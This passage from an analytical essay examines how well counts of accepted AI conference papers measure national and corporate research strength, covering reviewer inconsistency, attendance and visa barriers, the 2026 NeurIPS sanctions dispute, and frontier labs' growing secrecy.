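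Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Area chairs had marked some of their recommendations as open to change, and counting those as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of the papers they had disagreed about. The chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers and said the other committee had been right in only 7%.

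Some authors also replied only to the reviewers who liked their paper more, which could have increased disagreement between the two committees. This probably had little effect on the result, because it happened with 50 papers, of which NeurIPS accepted only two.

The committees were no more consistent when they were more selective. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the papers for talks or spotlights (a smaller honour) and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. For 26 of these 54 choices, the other committee rejected the paper outright. A second committee might therefore have picked a largely different "most elite" group for MacroPolo, which used the researchers whose papers were chosen for talks in 2022. Conferences also choose talks partly for their broad appeal, so selection isn't purely a judgement of quality.

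### Do reviewers' favourites matter more later?

Two committees could agree perfectly and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept whichever papers have the most references. To see whether reviewers had recognised important work, they checked seven years later how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers.

They found no significant correlation between review scores and citations for the 414 accepted papers (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

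The weak result for accepted papers counts less against peer review than it seems to. Papers that have all passed review differ less from one another than submissions do, which reduces any correlation among them. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of who will score the most points on a professional basketball team, but it matters a lot for who makes the team.

Later conferences show a similar pattern. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.15 between scores and citations for 4,920 accepted ICLR papers, and about 0.1 or less for NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023. At 0.15, scores account for about 2% of the variation in citations.

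*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compares the disruptiveness of 8,586 accepted ICLR papers and 13,716 rejected ones, using a measure that estimates from citation patterns how far a paper changed the direction of later work. The two groups had almost identical averages, and a slightly larger share of the rejected papers ranked in the top tenth (10.3%, against 9.5% of accepted papers). Reviewers also check whether a paper is correct and clearly written, and a sound paper need not be disruptive, but the result is a reason to doubt that acceptance is a good sign of a breakthrough.

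### Luck, bias and volume

Inconsistent reviewing does less harm to a ranking of countries than to a person's career, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over thousands of papers. Suppose acceptance is pure luck and every paper has a 25% chance. With *n* submissions, the standard deviation (typical variation) of the number accepted is √(*n* × 0.25 × 0.75).

| | Submissions | Average number accepted | Range in about 95% of reruns |
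|---|---|---|---|
| Large country | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,924–2,076 |
| Small institute | 40 | 10 | 5–15 |
| One researcher | 4 | 1 | 0–2 |

The country's total would rarely move by more than 4%, while the institute could triple its count from one year to the next without any change in its work. Almost a third of researchers with four submissions would have none accepted.

The same calculation applies to the NeurIPS 2025 ranking of countries by first author. China led the United States by 342 papers, and luck in reviewing would typically change that gap by about 55, so luck doesn't explain China's lead. South Korea led Britain by only 14 papers, and a second set of reviewers could easily have reversed their order, because luck would typically change that gap by about 19.

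Unlike random errors, bias does not average out over many papers. If reviewers were a tenth less likely to accept papers from the large country in the table, perhaps because of its authors' English, it would get 1,800 papers accepted instead of 2,000. If it submitted twice as many, it would lose 400. The consistency experiments would not detect this bias if both committees shared it. NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, but MacroPolo notes that senior area chairs and programme chairs can generally see them. Cortes and Lawrence argue that inconsistent mistakes are preferable to consistent ones, which could shut out the same kind of paper every time.

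Random errors can also distort a national ranking by rewarding countries that submit more papers. Suppose two countries each submit 1,000 good papers, but the first also submits 2,000 weaker ones and the second 4,000. Reviewers accept 60% of the good papers and 15% of the weaker ones. The first country gets 900 papers accepted (600 + 300) and the second gets 1,200 (600 + 600). The second country leads by a third although both did the same amount of good research, and this error would not average out over a larger number of papers.

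### Reviewing under strain

The error gets larger as reviewers find it harder to tell good papers from weak ones, and the growth of the conferences may be making this harder. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and accepted papers rose from 4,037 in 2024 to 7,896 in 2026.

Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate the effect at ICLR. They define a paper's quality as whatever its independent reviewers would agree on, and treat each review score as that quality plus random error. They calculate the size of the error from the scores reviewers posted each year before any discussion with authors. They then simulate conferences that accept the top 32% of papers by average score, roughly ICLR's rate in 2024 and 2025. A paper "belongs" on the accepted list if it is in the top 32% by quality.

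| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Accepted papers that belong | Accepted again in a rerun | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 67.5% | 56.4% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 65.7% | 54.3% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 64.8% | 53.6% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 63.9% | 52.4% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 58.5% | 47.0% | 25% |

The number of papers is the only real count in this table. The 2027 row uses scores from early November 2026, before ICLR had made its decisions. But the simulated reruns accept about half of the originally accepted papers again, as the real reruns at NeurIPS did.

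Reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much in 2025 as in 2023, so careless reviewing doesn't seem to explain the decline up to 2025. Over the same period, clear accepts fell from 12.0% of all scores to 7.8%, and by 2025 six in ten scores were just above or below the threshold. With so many papers bunched together, ordinary disagreement between reviewers can decide which ones are accepted. Arbuzov and colleagues could not tell whether the papers had become more mediocre or the reviewers more reluctant to praise them.

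For 2027, ICLR cut the number of possible scores from six to four, and the average number of reviews per paper fell from nearly four to about three. In the model, these two changes account for most of the drop between 2026 and 2027. Restoring the earlier number of reviews would reverse less than half of the drop, and would take about 50 years of full-time work on top of the 188 that the first round took, assuming three hours per review.

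Other evidence is more reassuring. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that NeurIPS decisions became more arbitrary between 2014 and 2021, although submissions grew more than fivefold. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) found only small changes in the quality of NeurIPS reviews between 2021 and 2025. Reviews may be about as good as they used to be while the papers have become harder to tell apart. Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend through 2025 in final scores, which reviewers give after reading the authors' replies. They argue that these scores partly converge without becoming more accurate, but only another experiment with two committees could show whether the discussions improve decisions.

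In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs warned that reviewers might not be qualified to judge some fast-growing topics, including language models. They also said that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, then kept quiet or criticised the paper in private. NeurIPS rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, so those rejections don't reflect the quality of the research.

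Some authors suspected that NeurIPS was also rejecting good papers for lack of space. The chairs denied this, saying they had accepted well under the number of papers the venue could hold. A strict limit would make acceptance a weaker guide to quality over time, because the same paper could be accepted one year and rejected the next if more people submitted.

### Papers and reviews written by AI

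Nobody has established why submissions to ICLR more than doubled in a year. People often blame AI tools that make papers easier to write, but Arbuzov and colleagues point out that review scores can't test this.

The clearest measurement comes from NeurIPS's 2026 position paper track, where the organisers checked submissions with Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. NeurIPS rejected 18.4% of the submissions for breaking the track's rules on AI use, and asked for evidence that people had been substantially involved in another 12.7%.

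BestHub's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* reports that the organisers had tested Pangram on older papers from another conference, on position papers they had generated with AI, and on text edited by hand. It also reports an objection that the process was circular, because the organisers used a high Pangram score to doubt an author's statement about AI use, then rejected the paper over the doubtful statement. The tests partly answer this objection by giving some idea of how often Pangram is wrong, but a wrongly flagged author would still have trouble proving the mistake.

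The 18.4% should not be applied to the main track. A position paper is mostly argument, which a chatbot can produce in minutes, whereas a typical main-track paper needs experiments or proofs. Pangram also scores the writing rather than the research behind it. A paper might score high because a scientist used AI to put a year of real results into fluent English, while a paper of AI's ideas rewritten by hand might not.

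Reviewers use AI too, and the conferences have different rules about it. Sokolov and Kogan report that in 2026 NeurIPS banned the use of language models in reviewing, except in one voluntary experiment. ICLR allowed them if reviewers disclosed their use, and ICML assigned each reviewer to either a strict or a permissive policy. Arbuzov and colleagues cite *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), which found that AI-assisted reviews were widespread and raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance. Papers probably get these reviews mostly by chance, so the effect on a large country's results should be small. It would be larger if AI-assisted reviewers preferred a writing style more common in some countries than others.

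### When careers depend on acceptance

Hiring committees, funders and promotion panels treat an acceptance at ICLR as evidence of good work, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. Chen and colleagues describe the pressure on doctoral students to publish at the top conferences. By 2021, Cortes and Lawrence had noticed that companies were starting to consider these publications in performance reviews. They advised against judging individuals this way, especially young researchers, whose luck is less likely to even out over so few papers. The Economist noted that the incentives are particularly strong in China. Graded lists like the China Computer Federation's make it easy for employers to decide which papers to reward.

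Researchers who need an acceptance and face unpredictable reviewers have good reason to keep submitting. They also tend to be optimistic about their chances. In 2021, the median author gave their NeurIPS paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about a quarter of papers got in.

A rejected paper can go straight to the next conference. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 had appeared at other venues. AAAI, whose deadline fell six days after the NeurIPS decisions, published 72 of them. If a paper has a 25% chance of acceptance each time, submitting it to up to four conferences in turn gives it a 68% chance of getting into one. Resubmission helps an analyst who counts several conferences, because a good paper that was unlucky at one will probably appear at another. But weak papers get more chances too, so a country's total partly reflects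 how persistent its authors are.

Some authors and reviewers collude to get papers accepted. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook 2026* says that those who do can have all their current papers rejected, and that the organisers will inform their employers and other conferences. Measures against collusion can also hurt honest authors, by making it harder to match their papers with suitable reviewers. Reviewers bid for the papers they want, which lets them ask for their friends' papers. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs relied less on bids and more on automatic matching, and admitted that this had probably introduced new errors.

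If universities in one country reward acceptances more than universities elsewhere do, their researchers will probably divide their work into more papers and submit them more often. That country's share of the conference would then rise even if it did no more research.

### A better filter than no filter

Defenders of conference counts can accept most of this and still argue that raw publication counts are worse, because they include papers that no reviewer has judged or that appeared at venues with very low standards.

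Evidence suggests that acceptance picks out better papers than chance would. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees accepted 99 of the same papers, more than twice the roughly 46 expected by chance. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, the noisiest year, the typical accepted paper was better than 75% of submissions, while the typical rejected paper was better than 38%.

The venue also gives a little information about later citations. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,710 papers on language processing from 2016. Publication at ACL's main conference correlated at 0.07 with citations in 2019, and publication at a workshop correlated at −0.08. Citations in 2017 predicted them far better, with a correlation of 0.85. This comparison makes early citations look somewhat better than they are, because a famous author or a fashionable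 topic can attract citations year after year whatever the quality of the paper.

A selective conference is therefore better at screening out weak papers than at finding the best ones. This screening is useful for a national ranking, especially when some countries produce more weak papers than others. In the earlier example of two countries with equal amounts of good research, a raw count of submissions would have put the second country ahead by 67%. Counting only accepted papers reduced that false lead to 33%. Counting only the accepted papers that later attracted many citations would probably reduce it further, but the ranking would have to wait for those citations to accumulate.

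## Who is missing because they cannot or will not take part?

Some researchers stay away from the big conferences because they cannot get a visa or pay for the trip, and in 2026 some Chinese researchers stayed away in protest. Travel problems strongly affect who attends a conference but have surprisingly little effect on who appears in its proceedings. A boycott can affect both, since researchers who take part may also stop submitting papers.

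### Attendance is a different measure

The best-known attendance figures come from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on AI. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) presents the series from the 2026 edition, which covers 2010 to 2025 and includes NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR. The figures come from the organisers or from what others have published online, and they combine in-person and remote attendance.

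The series can jump when a conference changes format. Online meetings tend to draw bigger audiences and are harder to count exactly. In its notes on the previous edition, which covered 13 conferences, Our World in Data says ICML's attendance probably spiked in 2021 because the meeting was virtual that year.

ICLR shows how far attendance can diverge from research output. The participant figures below come from ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025) and *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026), and the 2024 paper count comes from Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*.

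| ICLR | Location | Participants | Countries | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Online | 5,200 | 81 | 1,094 |
| 2023 | Kigali | 3,758 | 73 | 1,574 |
| 2024 | Vienna | 6,533 | 79 | 2,260 |
| 2025 | Singapore | 11,039 | 85 | 3,704 |
| 2026 | Rio de Janeiro | 9,954 | 80 | 5,355 |

In 2023 accepted papers rose by 44%, according to insideBIGDATA's *ICLR 2023 Paper Award Winners* (2023), while attendance fell by 28%. In 2026 papers rose by 45% and total attendance fell by 10%. In-person attendance fell more sharply that year, by about a third, from 10,435 to 7,054, while online attendance rose from 604 to 2,900.

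Many people at a conference are not there to present research. Chen and colleagues counted 3,836 different first authors at NeurIPS 2024, which had 13,307 attendees. Even if every first author had come, they would have made up only 29% of attendees. The others included co-authors, students looking for jobs, and company recruiters. NeurIPS 2025 drew roughly 25,000 people, and KrASIA found recruiters there working in both English and Chinese. Attendance is a decent measure of interest in AI until the venue is full.

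### How location changes who comes

ICLR publishes a list of countries with more than 200 participants, online or in person. The list changed between 2025 and 2026, when the conference moved from Singapore to Rio.

| Participants from | Singapore, 2025 | Rio de Janeiro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,172 | 2,375 |
| China | 1,946 | 1,804 |
| Singapore | 947 | 200 or fewer |
| Brazil | 200 or fewer | 377 |
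| Japan | 213 | 200 or fewer |
| Hong Kong | 207 | 200 or fewer |

Singapore's share of participants fell from 8.6% to 2% at most. Its researchers did not become four times less productive in a year.

The United States had more participants than China in both years, and 32% more in 2026. Counts of papers at the same 2026 conference ranged from a tie to a Chinese lead of more than two to one, depending on the counting rule. An official who used attendance to compare the two countries would get the order wrong under most of those rules.

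Holding ICLR 2023 in Kigali had an even larger effect on who came. It was the first major AI conference in Africa, and kayo-gh reports in *My First ICLR Experience* that African registrations rose to 261, from 16 at the previous in-person ICLR. That was still only about 7% of participants. The blogger lived nearby but still skipped the first three days, partly because of the ticket price, which no institution was covering, and partly because of work.

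### Visas, money and a place in the hall

For NeurIPS 2026, an author who needed an American visa had to buy a ticket, get an invitation letter, apply, and attend an interview at an embassy or consulate. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* (2026) warns that the wait for an interview is "highly variable" and that border officers may question even people who have a visa. It advises people who need an Australian visa to apply at least six to eight weeks before travelling.

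Authors who needed a visa had little time to get one. NeurIPS announced its decisions on 24 September and let authors state a preference for a city until 30 September, less than ten weeks before the Sydney meeting was due to open. Workshop authors had even less time, and NeurIPS told them that they very probably wouldn't get a visa decision before the meeting if they waited for an acceptance before applying.

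The visa process deters some researchers from trying to attend. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, has never attended NeurIPS, and told The Transmitter (*Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, 2026) that the difficulty of getting American visas was part of the reason. Roudi did not think any such conference was worth the time an Iranian has to spend on the application.

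Cost is another barrier. NeurIPS (2026) offers free registration and hotel rooms to some people who could not otherwise come, and gives priority to students and first-time attendees, among others. The help does not cover meals or flights, and for a student in Nairobi or Dhaka, the flight to Sydney might well be the largest expense.

Limited space may also keep some researchers away. NeurIPS (2026) guaranteed one author of each main-track paper a place at one of its three sites. Other co-authors had to compete with the general public for tickets. NeurIPS's *Author Registration* (2026) listed Sydney and Atlanta as sold out, although NeurIPS later released some remaining places. If too many presenters wanted the same city, NeurIPS allocated the places partly at random. Attendance at each site will therefore reflect venue capacity and chance as well as where researchers live.

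Having three sites should still help. Someone who cannot enter the United States can ask for Sydney or Paris, and a European student can take a train instead of flying to Australia.

### Why absent authors still count

Only one person needs to present a paper, and every author stays listed whether or not they attend. If five of a paper's six authors stay at home in Lagos, Nigeria gets the same credit in a fractional count by author as if all five had flown to Sydney. In a first-author count, the first author's country gets full credit even if someone else presents the poster. NeurIPS also promised that an author's choice of city would not affect whether it accepted the paper.

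A country can lose a paper to travel problems only if none of the authors can go and NeurIPS then revokes the acceptance, or if the authors expect this and never submit. If each author has a 30% chance of being unable to travel, a paper with one author has a 30% chance of having no presenter, while a paper with six authors whose travel problems are unrelated has a chance of 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%.

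But real co-authors often share the same problems. Six people at one university in Tehran hold passports from the same country, apply to the same embassy and draw on the same travel budget, so their risk as a team could be close to 30%. International teams have almost no such risk. The rule is hardest on small groups that work alone in countries whose citizens struggle to get visas, and those countries have few papers to lose. It probably has little effect on the comparison between China and the United States.

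Workshops are a partial exception because each one is assigned to a particular city. NeurIPS accepted 25.4% of workshop proposals for Paris and 21.5% for Sydney. Location affected the odds of acceptance, which is another reason to leave workshops out of a national count.

### Poorer countries

A shortage of computing power is a different sort of barrier because it stops people from doing the research at all. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model known for being cheap to train, took about 2.8 million hours of AI chip time, and Bakhtiarifard and colleagues call even that exorbitant. They also note that almost none of the world's 500 most powerful known supercomputers are in Africa. A conference count correctly shows little frontier research in a country without the computers to do it, but that doesn't mean the country lacks capable researchers.

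Bakhtiarifard and colleagues grouped authors at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS from 2006 to 2025 by the income level of the country where they worked. They found that low- and middle-income countries were clearly under-represented and that the imbalance had grown in recent years.

That finding is hard to reconcile with China's rise, because the World Bank classified China as an upper-middle-income country in 2024. In The Economist's count of NeurIPS 2025, China supplied the first author of 37% of papers. With China included, middle-income countries' share must have risen steeply since 2019. The finding makes more sense for countries poorer than China.

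The same count puts an upper limit on those countries' share of papers. China, the United States, South Korea, Britain and the EU together had 4,986 of the 5,763 papers, which leaves 777, or 13%, for everyone else. That remainder includes India and Brazil, but also Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Singapore, Australia and Israel, so the share of low- and middle-income countries other than China must be well below 13%.

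The Joint Research Centre has studied the mix of people at conferences more directly through a project called divinAI. In *Diversity in Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, Gomez, Porcaro and colleagues (2024) used it to measure diversity by gender, country and type of institution at seven conferences from 2007 to 2023: NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI, IJCAI, ECAI, ECML PKDD and RecSys, which covers recommender systems such as those that suggest films.

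Scores were low at all seven conferences, though they improved slightly over time. RecSys scored highest, followed by the general AI conferences, and NeurIPS and ICML scored lowest. Researchers from the EU, the United States and China had a strong presence, and China's grew in the last few years. Universities and research institutes dominated all the conferences, but companies were more visible at the machine learning ones.

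The two conferences with the lowest scores are also two of the three that analysts count most often. Their low scores do not prove that they shut anyone out. A conference can score low because it has few women or few types of institution, and its geographic diversity would be low even if flights were free for everyone if most of the research happened in a few countries. But an analyst who wants to know about research outside the leading countries should probably look beyond NeurIPS and ICML.

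### The sanctions dispute of 2026

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is based in California, so it has to obey American sanctions wherever the conference meets. Baptista reported for Reuters that before 2026 the foundation complied by refusing papers only from organisations on the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals list, which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers.

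On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook that linked to a government database much broader than the Specially Designated Nationals list it had used before. The Wire China reported that the database covered dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, and that the rule appeared to exclude their collaborators too. A university researcher with a co-author at one of those companies could therefore have had a paper excluded. Some coverage confused the two lists. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), for example, named the Specially Designated Nationals list as the new restriction.

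The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March. Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026) reports that the federation urged Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues unless NeurIPS promptly corrected the rule. Researchers elsewhere also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, publicly refused to review.

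Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for technology professionals, stopped funding trips to NeurIPS 2026. NeurIPS reversed the policy later the same day. In the notice on *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), the organisers blame a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, apologise, and say that there was "never an intention to restrict participation beyond our mandatory compliance obligations". They restored the narrower restriction but could not abolish it, because it follows from where the foundation is registered. It therefore still applies to the meetings in Sydney and Paris.

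Under the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST)'s *Statement* (2026), researchers applying for CAST-funded projects can no longer list NeurIPS 2026 papers among their representative achievements. The Wire China reported in mid-April that CAST had kept this position despite the apology. But the statement covers only CAST's own projects, not what universities reward, and it makes an exception for papers that China's national scientific societies have evaluated fairly.

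The China Computer Federation's threat was conditional, and NeurIPS met the condition. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)* lists NeurIPS 2026 in the Federation's top class, although the page is undated and may predate the dispute. There is no good evidence that the Federation carried out the threat.

Some of the damage remained after the apology. One former area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit, fearing that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. CAST and other national bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their meetings more competitive. Relations were already cooling on both sides. Ren Mengye of New York University, who was NeurIPS's communications chair in 2025, said people in America worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

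### What a boycott would do to the rankings

At NeurIPS 2025, China led the United States by 2,152 papers to 1,810 in The Economist's first-author count. China's lead would have disappeared if its laboratories had done the same research but sent 16% of those papers elsewhere. If they had sent a quarter elsewhere, China would have had 1,614 papers and the United States would have led by almost 200.

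The effect could be larger in absolute terms if a conference had a fixed number of places. If a quarter of the Chinese papers went elsewhere, papers from other countries would fill the 538 empty places. If those places were filled in proportion to each country's existing papers, the American total would rise by about 270 without any more American research. NeurIPS says it does not limit acceptances this way, so a boycott would more likely make the conference smaller than it would otherwise have been.

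The 2026 main track accepted 49% more papers than the 2025 one despite the dispute. That total doesn't show whether China's share fell, because growth elsewhere could have made up for the loss. Mixed teams also make a boycott less complete. One researcher at a Chinese university, who was undecided about submitting, pointed out that collaborators in other regions and companies had different priorities.

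Anyone comparing NeurIPS 2026 with earlier years should also look at conferences that had no such dispute. Authors who skipped the NeurIPS deadline in May could send the same paper to ICLR in the autumn. If China's share drops at NeurIPS but holds steady or rises at ICLR, the most likely explanation is that authors submitted to ICLR instead. A fall at both would be better evidence of a change in the research. Someone using a count based only on NeurIPS, like MacroPolo's, could not tell whether the research had changed or the papers had gone elsewhere.

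## What frontier work do companies keep out of conferences?

If a Chinese laboratory boycotts NeurIPS, analysts can still find the papers it sends to ICLR, but they cannot count research that a company decides not to publish at all. This omission is the most serious problem with conference counts for anyone who uses "frontier research" in the industry's sense, because only a few companies train the most capable models, and each would help its competitors by explaining how it does so.

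Companies keep some of the work missing from conferences secret, but much of it is public. They put some on their own websites, leave some as preprints, and publish some late or in journals.

### What companies publish themselves

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a technical report of about 100 pages instead of a conference paper. The report covers exam results and safety tests, but OpenAI wrote that it would give "no further details about the architecture", hardware, computing power, data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

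The GPT-4 Technical Report contains some science. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in advance from small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But nobody could build GPT-4 from the report, and conference reviewers would have had little to judge.

Most frontier labs now introduce new models this way. Many also publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model for dangerous abilities and what they found.

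Some self-published work would probably have done well at a conference. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a website called the Transformer Circuits Thread for its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This is difficult partly because a single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic trained a second network to re-express the activity of 512 neurons in a tiny language model as more than 4,000 "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features responded to one recognisable thing, such as DNA sequences or Hebrew text. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

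Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues developed nearly the same method at the same time, tested it on small open models, and presented it at ICLR 2024. A conference count gives them one paper and Anthropic none, although only Anthropic had applied the method to a model that millions of people used.

OpenAI also writes far more for its website than for academic readers. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) compares 424 of its web articles with 180 of its research publications from 2015 to 2025. Many of the web articles are presumably product announcements or policy statements, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much research OpenAI keeps off the academic record. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) supplements papers from ten top conferences with papers from elsewhere, partly because OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mistral mostly publish through their own channels.

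### Preprints, journals and late announcements

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 preprint by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, never appeared at a conference. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss *L* falls smoothly as the computing power *C* increases:

*L* ∝ *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>

Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. A company could therefore estimate how much a larger model would improve before paying to train it.

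An analyst could include such work by counting preprints, but only by giving up the quality filter, since anyone can post one.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models for anyone to download, posted a preprint about its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It published the work that September in *Nature*, a journal, so a count of conference papers misses it. The main idea was to let a model try many solutions to a problem and reward it when the final answer was correct, without first showing it how people reason. Eight reviewers examined the paper, about twice as many as a typical NeurIPS paper gets, and the published version added details such as the $294,000 cost of training R1 from an existing model.

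DeepSeek presented another paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, at ISCA, the leading conference on computer architecture. AI analysts don't usually count ISCA, and the Joint Research Centre, CSET and MacroPolo all leave it off their lists. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes how the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips and designed the model around the limits of that hardware, according to the abstract on Hugging Face's *Daily Papers*.

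Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, in a paper on its own website in May 2025. By then Google had been using one of the agent's discoveries for more than a year, during which outsiders had no way to know the work existed. The discovery, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

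### Work that stays secret

Evidence about undisclosed work is indirect, and some of it comes from announcements that omit key details. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms or explain how the models had found the weaknesses.

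Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Scoop*, an Axios report, and found that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared some unreleased models were too unsafe to release. If the companies never release these models, they may never publish much about how they built them, and analysts who judge the companies by their papers or products will underestimate their progress.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over publications by the outside groups that test their models, because they worried about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Evaluators' papers are one of the few ways the public gets independent information about unreleased models. A company that could veto these papers could keep secret both its own methods and what outsiders find out about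 them.

### How the labs became more secretive

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its traditional publishing. In February 2019 it released only a small version of GPT-2 because it worried that people would misuse the full model, which it released nine months later. It still described GPT-2's method, and the GPT-3 paper at NeurIPS in 2020 gave that model's size and main data sources.

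OpenAI's biggest move away from sharing its research came with GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share so much in the past. He said competition was the main reason for secrecy at the time and that he expected safety to become a more important reason later.

Google also began to limit publication. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff to publish papers only after the company had turned the work into products. This affected conference counts more than OpenAI's change did, because Google published much more. Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, reported that DeepMind, which Google owned but ran separately at the time, had produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022. Only Meta and Google's other researchers had produced a larger share.

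DeepMind's publication rules became stricter after it merged with Google's main AI team in 2023. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that more vetting and bureaucracy had made it harder to publish. The same investigation found that researchers could not publish papers that revealed secrets about Gemini, Google's main AI model, or had to delay them, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The Financial Times also reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

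A six-month embargo can delay a conference paper by much more than six months. Suppose a team finishes its work in March 2026 and the embargo covers submission as well as release. The team can't submit until September, so it misses the NeurIPS deadline in May. The next major machine learning conference it can submit to is ICLR, which meets the following spring. The paper would then enter the count in 2027, more than a year after the team finished.

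Researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models in a poor light, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If a lab withholds its bad results, it publishes fewer papers, and the ones it does publish make its models look better than they are. DeepMind told the Financial Times that its researchers could still publish and contribute to the wider field.

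Meta stayed open longer. Its research laboratory, FAIR, had published widely since 2013, and its Llama models were free to download. But in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". That October, The Information reported that Meta had added another round of review before FAIR could publish.

By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said little about how they trained their main models but published a good deal on safety and on what the models could do. Google still sent hundreds of papers to conferences, though probably fewer on the methods behind Gemini than it would have under its old rules.

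### What the paper counts show

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, runs the *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*, which counts AI articles in all kinds of venues. As of December 2024, it listed 11,213 for Google's parent, Alphabet, 10,706 for Microsoft, 4,316 for the Chinese technology company Alibaba and 3,032 for Meta. ETO's *OpenAI* page lists 166 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 56 appeared at top conferences. That count ranked OpenAI 38th, but it ranked first for citations per article, averaging 1,326.

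The next table combines ETO's figures with more recent counts from individual conferences. The Google figures come from the company's own announcements, including Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) and *Google at ICLR 2026* (2026). The figures for Chinese companies come from *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers*, an analysis by Data Party THU, a data research centre at Tsinghua.

| Company | Papers | Where and when |
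|---|---|---|
| Google | Over 175 | NeurIPS 2025 |
| Google | Over 95 | ICLR 2026 |
| Google | Over 130 | ICML 2026 |
| Alibaba | 137 | ICLR 2026 |
| ByteDance | 124 | ICLR 2026 |
| Tencent | 96 | ICLR 2026 |
| OpenAI | 56 | Top conferences, 2015–2025 |
| Anthropic | 5 | Top conferences, 2014–2024 |

Alibaba had more than twice as many papers at one conference as OpenAI had at all the top conferences in about a decade. People who used the two companies' models would probably not have expected this. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, is missing from Data Party THU's ICLR list, which goes down to the delivery company Meituan with 29 papers. If the list is complete to that point, DeepSeek had fewer papers at ICLR than Meituan.

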